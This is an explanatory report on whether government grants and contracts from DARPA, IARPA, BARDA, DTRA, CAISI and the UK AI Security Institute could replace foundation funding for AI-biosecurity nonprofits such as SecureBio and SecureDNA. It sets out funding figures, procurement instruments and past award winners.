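# Government grants and contracts as replacement funding for AI-biosecurity nonprofits

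## How are AI-biosecurity nonprofits funded, and what does government offer instead?

AI-biosecurity nonprofits work on the biological risks that artificial intelligence raises or could reduce. Their main worry is that AI models will help someone build or spread a dangerous pathogen, either by guiding people who lack laboratory training or by designing molecules that existing safeguards miss. A few private foundations supply much of their money. Governments spend far more than foundations on biological defence, and several public bodies now fund related work, including American defence and health agencies, the AI security institutes in the United States and Britain, and the European Union's AI Office. Whether government money could replace foundation money if the foundations cut back or left depends on what the nonprofits do, who pays for it today, and what an agency expects in return.

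### What the organisations do

Some of these nonprofits test AI models. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, writes benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) that measure how much a model knows about handling viruses and doing laboratory work. SecureBio announced in *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, that OpenAI and Meta had begun citing its benchmarks in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and dangers. By August 2026, SecureBio was reporting that frontier models outscored every human expert it had tested, with each expert tested in their own field.

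Other nonprofits work on DNA-synthesis screening. Companies make DNA to order, and screening software checks each order for sequences from dangerous organisms. SecureDNA provides free screening software that also looks for millions of altered sequences that would probably still do harm. IBBIS, a group in Geneva, co-wrote a paper showing that screening tools can detect AI-designed proteins once they are patched.

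SecureBio's second division looks for outbreaks by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. It does this without targeting particular pathogens, so it could detect an engineered one that isn't on any watch list. Getting from a sample to a usable result takes about fourteen days, and SecureBio wants to cut that to three.

Other nonprofits do policy research. NTI | bio, the biological programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, held an event on Capitol Hill in September 2025 with Senator Todd Young as honorary co-host. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London submits evidence to parliamentary inquiries, and in 2025 it was working out the costs and benefits of making DNA screening compulsory in Britain.

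Donors cover the cost of most of this work because it has no paying customers. AI companies pay for some evaluations, but the nonprofits give away software and brief legislators for free.

### Where the money comes from

The largest of those donors is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. On 1 April 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity within the year. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), the call that went with the announcement and closed on 11 May, gave the total of its biosecurity grants to date only as "hundreds of millions". The plan was out of date within months. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from September 2026, gives these figures:

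| Period | Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $30 million |
| 2025 | $65 million |
| 2026, to September | more than $150 million |

These sums also cover a lot of work outside AI. The same team pays for stockpiles of protective masks, air disinfection, and work on mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules). AI-biosecurity nonprofits therefore receive less than the totals, but the published figures don't show how much less.

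Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that just over $200 million of that came from other donors, so Good Ventures supplied roughly 80%. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

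SecureBio's funding looks somewhat less concentrated. Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, a profile compiled from US tax filings, lists eight grantmakers that gave a total of $4.6 million in 2023 and 2024. About 86% came from three donors: Good Ventures ($1.9 million), the Aphorism Foundation ($1.2 million) and Founders Pledge ($890,000). These shares are rough because such filings run late and miss some donors. The filings also predate SecureBio's largest grant by far, $17.2 million in August 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. The field also has smaller funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported SecureDNA, and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund that concentrates on DNA synthesis and safeguards for biological AI models.

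If Coefficient Giving withdrew, many of its grantees would probably find no other donor able to replace its share of their funding, and have to shrink or close. Nothing suggests that it is about to withdraw. Its biosecurity giving has grown at least fivefold in two years, and it expects new philanthropic money to enter the field. But this growth would also make a later withdrawal more harmful, because organisations that had used larger budgets to hire staff would need more replacement funding.

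### What a foundation's money allows

General support, which an organisation may spend on any part of its mission, is the hardest kind of gift to replace. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) records a grant of $4 million over three years on those terms. SecureBio can spend such money on rent, reserves, an evaluation that no client ordered, or lobbying within the limits tax law sets for charities.

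A restricted grant pays only for a named project. Three months after the general-support award, the same funder recommended another $3.43 million, which Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025) ties to SecureBio's early-warning programme. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million may also pay only for detection. It comes with a one-year plan that sets specific targets: results in three days, 80 billion pairs of sequence reads a week, and nasal-swab collection in three more cities. But SecureBio reports that the grant doesn't limit what any part of the organisation may research, publish or say.

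Foundations can still start to act like customers. Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned in the 2025 letter against fitting grantees into the funder's own vision "almost like subcontractors". A grantee with one dominant donor may feel pressure to fit that donor's vision whatever the grant agreement allows, so foundation-funded nonprofits vary in how independent they are.

### What an agency can sign

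The U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) classifies most federal awards by who benefits. An agency must use a procurement contract when the main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. It must use a grant or cooperative agreement when the main purpose is to transfer something of value to the recipient for a public purpose that a law authorises. The agency uses a grant if it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work, and a cooperative agreement if it does.

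If an agency wants to know, for its own decisions, whether a new AI model helps novices grow a virus, it is buying a service and should sign a contract for the study. An agency with legal authority to strengthen research in the field could fund much the same study through a grant, or through a cooperative agreement if its own scientists will help design the trial.

The statute makes contracts easier for agencies to use than grants. An agency may choose a contract whenever it decides one is appropriate in a specific case, but it can award a grant only for a public purpose that a law authorises it to support. A nonprofit hoping to replace a foundation grant with a government grant may first find that no agency has a suitable grant programme.

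Contracts differ in who bears the risk of cost overruns. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays allowable costs as they arise. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum and the contractor absorbs any excess. The National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) reports that a revision to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, made fixed-price contracts the default in July 2026. Most other types now need the agency head's approval above set dollar thresholds. A fixed price suits a standard laboratory test better than an experiment nobody has run before, because a small nonprofit would have to guess the price of the new experiment and cover any overrun.

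Some agencies can step outside these categories by using an "other transaction". Halchin's *Other Transaction (OT) Authority* (2011) explains that no statute or regulation defines the term, and that only agencies authorised by Congress may use one. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's training university for buyers, describes other transactions as legally binding instruments that the Defense Department may use for research and prototypes. They are generally exempt from federal procurement law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019). The two sides can therefore negotiate terms that a standard contract fixes. MITRE's *Go Beyond the FAR with an OT* (2019) lists payment milestones, the length of the agreement and the handling of intellectual property among them. This flexibility is meant to attract organisations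 that do not usually sell to the government, including most AI-biosecurity nonprofits. However, a nonprofit without a good lawyer may give up protections that other kinds of agreement would have provided by default.

Framework agreements cause the most confusion because their headline figures look like income. In March 2026, MRIGlobal (2026), a nonprofit research institute in Kansas City, announced a contract worth up to $148 million over five years with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. That figure is a ceiling, and MRIGlobal receives money only when the CDC issues a task order, which is a specific job with its own price. The CDC decides which public health needs each job will address.

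A basic ordering agreement promises even less. The FAR's *Basic ordering agreements* (2026), effective from March 2026, states that such an agreement "is not a contract" and must not imply that any orders will follow. The agreement sets terms for work that an agency may want later. Before each order, the contracting officer must still follow the normal rules on competition, and work cannot start until the order has a price or, in some cases, a ceiling price. Both sides must also review the agreement every year. A nonprofit that announces one can sell to the agency more quickly but has not yet received any revenue from it.

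Finally, a nonprofit can work as a subcontractor. A larger organisation, the prime contractor, signs with the government and hires the nonprofit for part of the job. This spares the nonprofit much of the bidding, but its contract is with the prime, which passes down many of the government's terms.

The table gives the usual answers to four questions about each instrument. The text of a particular award can depart from them.

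| Instrument | Who sets the task | Who owns the product | When payment comes | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General support | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | Up front or in yearly instalments | The term runs out and the donor does not renew |
| Restricted grant | The nonprofit proposes a project and the donor agrees to it | Usually the nonprofit | Up front or in instalments, sometimes after milestones | The term runs out, or the donor withholds an instalment |
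| Government grant | The nonprofit, within the agency's programme | The nonprofit, with a licence for the government | In short-term advances or as reimbursement | The term runs out, or the agency ends it on grounds in the award's terms |
| Cooperative agreement | The nonprofit and the agency together | As for a government grant | As for a government grant | As for a government grant |
| Contract | The agency | The government receives the deliverables; clauses divide the rights in data and inventions | After delivery, or against invoiced costs | Completion, default, or termination for the government's convenience |
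| Other transaction | Both sides, by negotiation | Whoever the agreement names | Often at agreed milestones | On the agreed terms |
| Framework agreement with task orders | The agency, order by order | As the framework's clauses provide | Only under an order | The agency stops ordering, or ends an order early |
| Subcontract | The prime, within its own contract | As the prime's terms provide | When the prime pays, often after the government has paid the prime | The prime ends it, or loses its own contract |

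Under the U.S. Code, an agency head may give a nonprofit ownership of equipment bought with research money if the nonprofit's primary purpose is scientific research. This might cover SecureBio's sequencing machines, but probably not a policy institute's computers. Britain and the European Union also separate grants from purchases, under their own rules.

### Nonprofits that already live on contracts

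Some nonprofits use these instruments routinely. MRIGlobal has done contract research for government and commercial clients since 1943. Battelle, in Ohio, manages national laboratories for the US Department of Energy. RAND, the policy research institute in California, runs research centres that federal agencies sponsor. These organisations employ people who write bids, keep accounts in the form that government auditors expect and run secure facilities, and they spread the cost over many contracts. If a foundation stopped funding them, they might lose a project or a team, but the loss would not threaten the institution.

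SecureBio, SecureDNA, IBBIS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience grew with philanthropic funding. The two groups overlap somewhat. RAND also accepts foundation money and produced an index of risky AI-enabled biological tools with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, while SecureBio has won some government work. Still, replacing gifts with government money is a problem for the foundation-funded group. Its members would have to build the contracting systems that Battelle already has while losing the unrestricted money that would pay for them. Government awards are a poor substitute for this purpose because they limit how much a recipient may charge for rent and administration.

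Government funding would be easier to get for some kinds of work than for others. Detection is an obvious candidate. The President's budget for fiscal year 2026 proposed $50 million for a planned "Biothreat Radar", though Congress would have to appropriate the money, and SecureBio's detection team has published ideas on how to build it. An agency might also order model evaluations for its own use. Agencies seem unlikely to fund advocacy, however. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals invited advocacy for enforceable DNA-screening laws and cited the funder's past support for the 501(c)(4) arm of Blueprint Biosecurity, a type of affiliate that US tax law allows to lobby far more than a charity can.

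## What do DARPA, IARPA, BARDA and DTRA buy, and can a small nonprofit sell it to them?

DARPA, IARPA, BARDA and DTRA mainly buy research and technology for their own missions. Their purchases include software for assessing DNA sequences, medical tests, sensors and help for other countries' laboratories. A small nonprofit may legally bid for much of this work, and several AI-biosecurity nonprofits have the skills to do some of it. But the announced winners are companies, universities and contract-research institutes such as Battelle. No published award appears to have gone to a nonprofit funded mainly by foundations. Such awards are probably rare, but some may exist because small awards often go unannounced.

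### DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and it pays outside teams to do that research. Its Biological Technologies Office solicits work through broad agency announcements, which describe problems and leave bidders to propose solutions. DARPA's *Biological Technologies* (2025), the office's general call, was open from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026.

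Some of the topics in that call come close to what AI-biosecurity nonprofits do. The office wanted new ways to assess biological foundation models (AI models trained on large amounts of biological data) partly or wholly by computation instead of laboratory experiments. It also wanted technologies to keep AI safe and secure when it speeds up biological research, and tools for detecting engineered pathogens and tracing them to their source. SecureBio could plausibly have proposed something on any of these.

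However, the fit is narrower than the list suggests. DARPA wants work that protects American troops, and it excludes research that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements" to existing practice. It might pay a nonprofit to invent a way to measure whether a model can design a working virus, but probably not to run an established benchmark on each new model, which evaluators need to do to keep their results current.

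A bidder must first send a short abstract. DARPA then either invites a full proposal or explains why it declined, and it won't review uninvited proposals. Reviewers give most weight to scientific merit, then to relevance to DARPA's mission, then to realistic costs. Awards under the call can be procurement contracts, cooperative agreements or "other transaction" agreements, but not ordinary grants. Foreign organisations may apply, so in principle IBBIS could bid from Geneva.

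The call gave no typical award size, but it offered a faster route for proposals of up to $2 million. If the bidder accepts DARPA's prescribed terms, the award should follow within 30 days of the selection notice. This is probably DARPA's best opening for a small nonprofit, because the call came with model agreements that leave less for lawyers to negotiate. Those agreements also make it harder for the nonprofit to refuse a term it dislikes.

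DARPA issues separate calls for individual programmes, and these can move quickly. On 11 February it posted the call for *Protean* (2026), a programme to find ways to restore proteins that chemical weapons have disabled. It held an online briefing for bidders nine days later, and abstracts were due on 12 March and full proposals on 7 May. A nonprofit that had not already been watching DARPA would have had about a month to find partners and an idea before the abstract deadline.

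DARPA's 2026 programmes that combine AI with biology mostly aim to build new capabilities. Through its PENG programme, DARPA wants a general platform for editing proteins with molecular machinery that AI models help to design. In June, DARPA (2026) published a topic on using protein sequences to predict how a pathogen will interact with its host, under the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which only for-profit companies may enter. Some AI-biosecurity nonprofits might regard such software as a hazard to evaluate as well as a tool for defence.

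The clearest recent evidence of who wins at DARPA comes from a prize contest. DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) reports that finalists had 24 hours to search 600 to 800 terabytes of data for signs that someone had released or altered a pathogen. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory prepared the data, so no team had to handle a real pathogen. In the final round, Team Crits-Christoph & Hakim won $50,000, Team Kannadasan won $30,000, and Aclid, a company that makes DNA-screening software, won $10,000. DARPA also gave honours without money to university laboratories, including one at Carnegie Mellon. A small group with a good method can enter a contest like this, but the whole prize fund was only $180,000, and first prize in the final round would pay a scientist for less than a year.

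### IARPA and Fun GCAT

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and does for the intelligence agencies roughly what DARPA does for the armed forces. It typically funds several teams to work on the same problem, has other laboratories test their results, and pays in phases.

IARPA's programme closest to AI biosecurity was Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats, or Fun GCAT. Its stated aim, when IARPA (2018) announced it, was to prevent the accidental or intentional creation of biological threats. Conventional screening software checks a DNA sequence against a table of known dangerous ones. According to IARPA's *Fun GCAT*, this method ignores what the DNA does, cannot process short or highly engineered sequences, and often needs an expert to follow up. IARPA wanted software that could work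 out which organism any sequence came from, what it did and how dangerous it was.

Bidders had less than seven weeks in the autumn of 2016 to submit proposals. IARPA (2016) expected the programme to run from April 2017 to October 2020, but it started in June 2017 and the end date moved to September 2022. IARPA chose five prime contractors: Battelle, Harvard University, Virginia Tech, the nonprofit research institute SRI International, and Signature Science, a company in Austin, Texas. Six government and university bodies, including Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Army's infectious-disease institute, helped test the results.

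Signature Science's first award, in September 2017, was worth $2.9 million, Intelligence Community News reported. The company won another $1.9 million for the third and final phase, according to the same outlet's *Signature Science wins IARPA Fun GCAT Phase 3 funding*. These two awards alone total $4.8 million, more than the $4 million in general support that SecureBio received from Open Philanthropy in 2024. But Signature Science had to share its money with partners, and the money paid for only one project.

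Signature Science worked with Rice University and other partners to build two software tools, SeqScreen and S2FAST, for DNA sequences of 50 to 1,000 base pairs. Teams across the programme used neural networks to learn patterns common to sequences with similar origins and functions. IARPA reports a 500-fold gain in computing efficiency over earlier methods and stable performance on sequences shorter than 50 base pairs. The programme also produced cell-based tests for genes that disrupt the immune system, and its researchers discovered new functions for dozens of viral genes.

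Some of this software is still available. SeqScreen is open source and did well in a later government test. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) ran 999 DNA fragments through six screening tools, including SeqScreen. Every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97% of all fragments correctly. The results were anonymous, so they don't show how SeqScreen ranked. The test was easier than the problem IARPA had set, because it used fragments of 200 base pairs and was designed to leave out ambiguous cases. It therefore provides little evidence of how well the software judges short or heavily engineered DNA.

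Battelle now sells a screening product called UltraSEQ, which was in the same test. Battelle's Fun GCAT contract was for threat-assessment software, but it is unclear whether UltraSEQ contains any of that work. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) used UltraSEQ as one of four tools to sort about 1.1 million sequences by whether a DNA company should flag them.

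Signature Science also won money to adapt SeqScreen for pocket-sized sequencers that read much longer stretches of DNA. Signature Science's *National Security* advertises FFBS, a portable, battery-powered kit that runs the company's software and can report both known and unknown threats. The Naval Research Laboratory has been preparing Navy personnel, most of whom have little or no experience of sequencing, to use the kit. Its software may derive from Fun GCAT, though neither organisation says so.

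SecureDNA's software and the Common Mechanism, a free tool from NTI and IBBIS, met the same standard in the 2025 test. Philanthropy can evidently fund screening tools that are as good on basic cases as those from IARPA's contractors. IARPA would be a poor replacement for that money because its programmes end on a set date, while a free screening service needs staff and an updated database for as long as DNA companies rely on it.

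### BARDA

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is part of the US Department of Health and Human Services. It helps companies develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostics for pandemics and attacks, and it usually solicits proposals through broad agency announcements. The work it funds is supposed to lead to a product that regulators can approve and that hospitals or stockpile managers can buy.

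Groups that evaluate AI models or write policy recommendations have no medical product to take through clinical trials, so they can't compete for most of BARDA's budget. Even developers with a suitable product can lose their funding, as some did when BARDA cancelled mRNA vaccine projects in 2025.

Diagnostics come closest to the nonprofits' work. BARDA's innovation division, DRIVe, has paid for tests that use untargeted sequencing on patients' samples; SecureBio uses the same method on wastewater. Signature Science won about $665,000 over 13 months to build a prototype that automates sample preparation. The company had begun developing the method with its own money in 2023, which a nonprofit without reserves could not easily do. Another company, BugSeq, won a second DRIVe award for AI software that turns such sequencing data into a report, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *BugSeq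 announces second BARDA DRIVe award to develop AI-driven bioinformatic reporting*.

SecureBio looks for outbreaks and does not diagnose patients, so it would have to build a clinical product to fit DRIVe's purpose. The sums are also small. In rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*, Simon Grimm of SecureBio estimates that DRIVe spent $3–4 million on developing these sequencing tools. Grimm was arguing for more federal spending in SecureBio's own field, but the estimate is consistent with the size of the Signature Science award. SecureBio's $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation is more than four times the top of that estimate.

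Grimm also reports that no US government programme uses this kind of sequencing at scale. The CDC's wastewater and traveller programmes, which could adopt it, together spend about $37 million a year on their public-private components. If they did, the CDC would be a more natural customer for SecureBio than BARDA.

### DTRA

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) works to protect the United States and its forces from weapons of mass destruction. It buys biological work in several ways, which suit very different organisations.

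A small nonprofit's best chance is probably DTRA's call for fundamental research, which runs from 2024 to 2034. Universities, companies and nonprofit research organizations can apply. DTRA makes about 30 awards a year under the call, most of them grants and none of them procurement contracts. Applicants can write to DTRA about its general research themes at any time, but particular topics have their own deadlines. DTRA strongly encourages applicants to send a short white paper first. SecureBio might propose a new method for picking out an engineered genome in a mixed sample. A policy institute would struggle to describe its work as fundamental research.

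DTRA also has a five-year call for applied research, covering technologies between a proof of concept and an early prototype. *DTRA BAA Topic Call 7* (Apadula and Levin) reports that the agency has added a topic on detecting engineered genomes, which again is close to SecureBio's work. Awards under this call can be large for a small organisation. In September 2025, DTRA signed a contract with Aeris, a Colorado company, worth $11.6 million if the agency uses every option (DTRA, 2025).

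For DTRA, biological threat reduction mostly means helping partner countries detect and report dangerous diseases. Battelle (2026) announced in February that it was the only winner of a contract for scientific partnerships in this field. The contract has a base value of $52.9 million and could reach $93.3 million.

Six large companies, including Jacobs, Fluor and Parsons, share a much bigger DTRA framework for threat reduction abroad. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* puts its combined value at $3.5 billion over ten years. Federal Compass' *HDTRA125DE004*, the entry for Jacobs's share, lists seven offers and no money yet obligated under Jacobs's contract. Six of the seven bidders won, which suggests that the main obstacle was being big enough to bid. The work covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, and a prime contractor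 may have to deliver it in many countries.

Another DTRA framework has a ceiling of $4 billion and includes a pool for artificial intelligence and data science. SRC, a not-for-profit research company in Syracuse, New York, won a place on it (SRC 2024). AFCEA reports that DTRA guaranteed each winner only $50,000 and set aside $500,000 for these guarantees, which implies ten winners. The winners may compete for task orders until 2034. A small nonprofit could spend more than the guaranteed $50,000 bidding for task orders and win none.

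DTRA has also bought through a consortium, a standing group of companies and research bodies that compete for projects. In September 2025 the Medical Technology Enterprise Consortium sought proposals on DTRA's behalf, on subjects that included automated sampling, sequencing and analysis, according to the University of Utah. Joining such a consortium costs less than qualifying for a multibillion-dollar framework, so it may suit SecureBio's detection team better.

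The DTRA purchase that looks most like SecureBio's own work is RABITS. G2Xchange's *Real-Time Analysis of Biosecurity Threats from Sequencing (RABITS)*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, lists DTRA as both buyer and funder and shows that about half the contract period has passed. The public entry doesn't name the contractor or give a price, and no organisation appears to have announced the win. RABITS may be a task order, since the entry has a heading for task-order obligations. If so, only organisations that already held a place on the parent framework could have competed for it.

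### Who wins

These examples come from award notices and winners' own announcements. They are incomplete and probably over-represent organisations that issue press releases.

| Type of organisation | Winners |
|---|---|
| Companies | Signature Science (IARPA and BARDA), BugSeq (BARDA), Netrias (DARPA and DTRA), Aeris and six large contractors (DTRA), Aclid (DARPA prize) |
| Universities | Harvard and Virginia Tech (IARPA), University of Nebraska (DTRA), Carnegie Mellon and Rice laboratories (DARPA contest honours) |
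| Contract-research nonprofits | Battelle (IARPA and DTRA), SRI International (IARPA), SRC (DTRA) |
| Foundation-funded nonprofits | None found |

Nonprofits such as Battelle, SRI International and SRC can sell to these agencies, but they already have the contracting staff that a group like IBBIS would have to hire.

Past winners also tend to win again. Netrias used a DARPA award to build AI software that predicts whether bacteria can cause disease, and reports that DTRA then paid to extend it to viruses. A Rice laboratory that DARPA honoured in the 2026 contest had received Fun GCAT money in 2020, according to Rice University's *Rice computer scientists race ahead in pathogen-detection DARPA challenge*. Some universities have a standing relationship with the Pentagon that a newcomer can't match. The University of Nebraska's National Strategic Research Institute (NSRI) is one of the Pentagon's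 designated university research centres, and NSRI (2023) announced $5 million from DTRA to continue existing projects in chemical and biological defence.

The lack of foundation-funded winners has two possible explanations. The agencies may prefer established contractors, or the nonprofits may seldom have applied, because foundation money was easier to get and came with fewer conditions. The agencies don't routinely publish the names of losing bidders, so we can't tell from the award records which matters more. If the nonprofits have mostly stayed away, they might win more often than they have so far once they had a reason to bid.

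SecureBio, at least, can win federal work. Federal Compass' *1333ND25GNB100004* records a $331,800 order to SecureBio in October 2025, under an agreement on assessing AI's chemical and biological capabilities. The buyer was the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, rather than one of these four agencies.

### What the agencies do not buy

None of the four solicits policy advocacy or criticism of the government's own programmes. An agency has no reason to commission a campaign for compulsory DNA screening, or a report arguing that its own pathogen research is unsafe. The closest topic to policy research in DARPA's general call is the market conditions that affect the financing of biological products. An economist might win that work, but it would not pay for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's evidence to Parliament or NTI | bio's events for legislators.

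Much of the nonprofits' technical work also falls outside what these agencies usually fund. An agency may pay to develop a tool but not to maintain it. IARPA paid teams to develop screening software, which is different from paying SecureDNA to run a free service for DNA companies around the world. Public benchmarks also need maintenance, because they need new questions whenever the old ones become too easy for models.

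### Getting in as a subcontractor

For most of these nonprofits, the most realistic way to get this funding is to join a prime contractor's team. The prime looks for partners when an agency issues a call for proposals, or earlier if it expects one, and assigns each partner a share of the work and the budget in its proposal.

A partner's job can be very specialised, as it was in Fun GCAT. In the third phase, Signature Science worked with the University of Maryland, Rice University and Fraunhofer USA, a nonprofit research organisation, ExecutiveBiz reported. Fraunhofer handled software engineering and quality assurance for 18 months, according to Fraunhofer USA CMA's *IARPA-Funded Research Aims to Develop Rapid Identification of Gene-Based BioThreats*. Its job was to make sure that code from a scattered team worked properly, while others supplied the biology. Battelle similarly worked with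 companies, and Intelligence Community News' *Battelle tapped for IARPA Fun GCAT program* lists Ginkgo, One Codex and the DNA manufacturer Twist as its collaborators.

The DNA-screening nonprofits already know some of the likely prime contractors. Staff from SecureDNA and IBBIS wrote the 2025 comparison of screening tools with scientists from Battelle, Signature Science and the defence contractor RTX BBN. The nonprofits could offer a prime something it lacks, such as SecureDNA's database of altered sequences. SecureBio could offer its benchmarks.

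Netrias got its DARPA money through the Small Business Technology Transfer programme, which requires a company to share the work with a university or another nonprofit research institution. SecureBio might qualify as that partner, although the company would still lead the project and hold the agreement with DARPA.

Subcontractors still have to do some of the paperwork. For its general biology call, DARPA expected a proposal to justify each partner's costs in detail, including labour hours, materials and travel. A partner's share can also be small. If the four organisations on Signature Science's team had split the $1.9 million for the third phase equally, each would have received $475,000, which might pay two or three specialists for a year to work on tasks that fit the prime's proposal. A prime that leads the work normally keeps more than an equal share, leaving less for its partners.

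## What have AI security institutes and the EU AI Office paid for?

The US and British AI security institutes and the EU AI Office buy tests of how far an AI model could help someone do dangerous biology, which are close to what SecureBio already makes. They have also bought such tests from nonprofits funded largely by philanthropy, which DARPA, IARPA, BARDA and DTRA do not appear to have done. But the contracts are small. The largest known contract with a single supplier was worth £950,000 and went to the consulting firm Deloitte. The largest known contract led by a nonprofit is probably worth about €1.8 million, and six organisations share the work over three years.

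### CAISI's five suppliers

CAISI tests frontier models for chemical and biological capabilities before release. On 14 August 2025 it signed basic ordering agreements for this work with five suppliers, according to NIST's award notice, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). NIST's solicitation, published under the same title, asked for evaluations and benchmarks "on an as needed basis". The requirement was new, so no bidder had an incumbent's advantage, and NIST opened the competition to everyone.

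The five winners were Battelle, Deloitte's American consulting arm, Frontier Design Group in Virginia, SecureBio and Signature Science. Battelle and Signature Science had worked on IARPA's Fun GCAT. Signature Science is a subsidiary of the Southwest Research Institute, a Texas nonprofit that does contract research. SecureBio was probably the only winner that relied mainly on donations.

The five suppliers probably share the notice's $3 million ceiling rather than having $3 million each, though the wording leaves some doubt. NIST announced the five agreements together and gave one "total agreement ceiling value" for them. Signature Science (2025), announcing its own selection, described CAISI as issuing task orders "under a $3M ceiling". Federal Compass lists a $3 million ceiling for SecureBio's agreement alone, and NIST's notice lists the same figure for Battelle's. But federal contract records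 often repeat a shared ceiling in each holder's entry, so those two entries fit either reading.

If the suppliers share the $3 million ceiling, CAISI can spend no more than that on all of them under these agreements. The agreements run for one year, to 17 August 2026, and NIST may extend them for up to four more. An even split over five suppliers and five years would give each supplier at most $120,000 a year, barely enough to pay one experienced scientist. If each supplier had its own $3 million ceiling, the total would be $15 million, which is less than the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio in one grant in August 2026.

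SecureBio's October 2025 order, for $331,800, used about 11% of the $3 million. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the year by SecureBio's executive director and its director of AI, briefly mentions the work as a "Bio R&D contract" and doesn't describe what SecureBio will deliver. As of December 2025, Federal Compass listed no other order under the agreement, and no later order seems to be public. Neither NIST nor SecureBio appears to have announced whether the agreement continued past August 2026, but NIST could have extended it without a press release.

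Signature Science's announcement gives a better idea of what CAISI could order. The company has sold AI safety consulting since 2023. It runs laboratory uplift studies, in which novices attempt expert-level work with a model's help. It also does red teaming, in which its specialists pose as attackers and try to extract dangerous information from a model. SecureBio's best-known products are benchmarks, so the two might get different work, but they could also compete for the same orders.

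### Britain's contracts

UK AISI buys through its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its first known purchase in biology was a £235,084 contract that DSIT awarded without a competition in January 2024 to FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds AI systems for biology (DSIT, 2024). The contract covered eight weeks of work on "tool-enabled bio evals", presumably tests of what a model can do in biology when it can also use outside software.

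DSIT's notice for this award classes the job as "works", a category normally meant for construction, and marks FutureHouse as not being a voluntary, community or social enterprise. Anyone searching British records for contracts with charities would miss it, and may miss other awards to nonprofits for the same reason.

The next two contracts came in the summer of 2024. In July, Deloitte beat three other bidders to a £400,000 contract. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the work as a suite of automated benchmarks covering "the full range" of relevant chemical and biological capabilities in language models. This is very close to SecureBio's main work, but DSIT doesn't name the losing bidders, so we can't tell whether SecureBio was one of them.

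A month later Imperial College Projects, a company linked to Imperial College London, won £210,281 to run an uplift study, for which only two organisations had bid. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) describes a study in which the supplier would recruit people with varying biology expertise and have them carry out a laboratory task with help from a Google-based search, a state-of-the-art language model or a human expert. The comparison with search matters most for policy, because a model that only repeats what Google already offers adds little risk. The comparison with a human expert gives a rough idea of how much further the risk could grow.

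Deloitte's second and largest contract, won in February 2025 against two other bidders, was worth £950,000 and was meant to expand the automated benchmarks and support uplift studies in biology. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) lists the work as writing questions, tasks and grading rubrics, and supplying human experts to grade answers and set a baseline for comparison with the model. UK AISI would give detailed guidance on each deliverable. Deloitte was likely to subcontract 9% of the contract, or about £85,500, for laboratory studies. That left little money for nonprofit subcontractors, and none for those without access to a laboratory.

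It is unclear why a consulting firm did so well. All three competitive notices list price as the only award criterion, but price alone would be a poor basis for choosing who writes virology questions, and the form may not record how DSIT scored quality. Another possible reason is that DSIT tendered the first Deloitte contract and the Imperial one through standing lists of approved suppliers, so it didn't have to advertise either openly. A nonprofit that had not joined the right list could not have bid and probably would not have heard about the work. However, the contracts attracted only two to four bids each, so a specialist group that did get in would have had reasonable odds.

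UK AISI has also paid a nonprofit to review its methods of risk assessment. SaferAI, a Paris nonprofit that models AI risks, won the £63,543 contract in October 2025 (DSIT, *Justification*, 2025). It was the only bidder because DSIT concluded that, for technical reasons, no other supplier could do the job.

These five contracts total about £1.86 million. Deloitte won 73% of that, the two nonprofits 16% and Imperial the rest. These shares are rough because UK AISI may well have bought other biological work under vaguer titles.

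### Britain's grants

UK AISI also gives grants, which may be easier for nonprofits to use than contracts because the applicant proposes the project. AISI's *Grants* page says the Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* gives the programme's total as £5 million, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant or 100 at the minimum.

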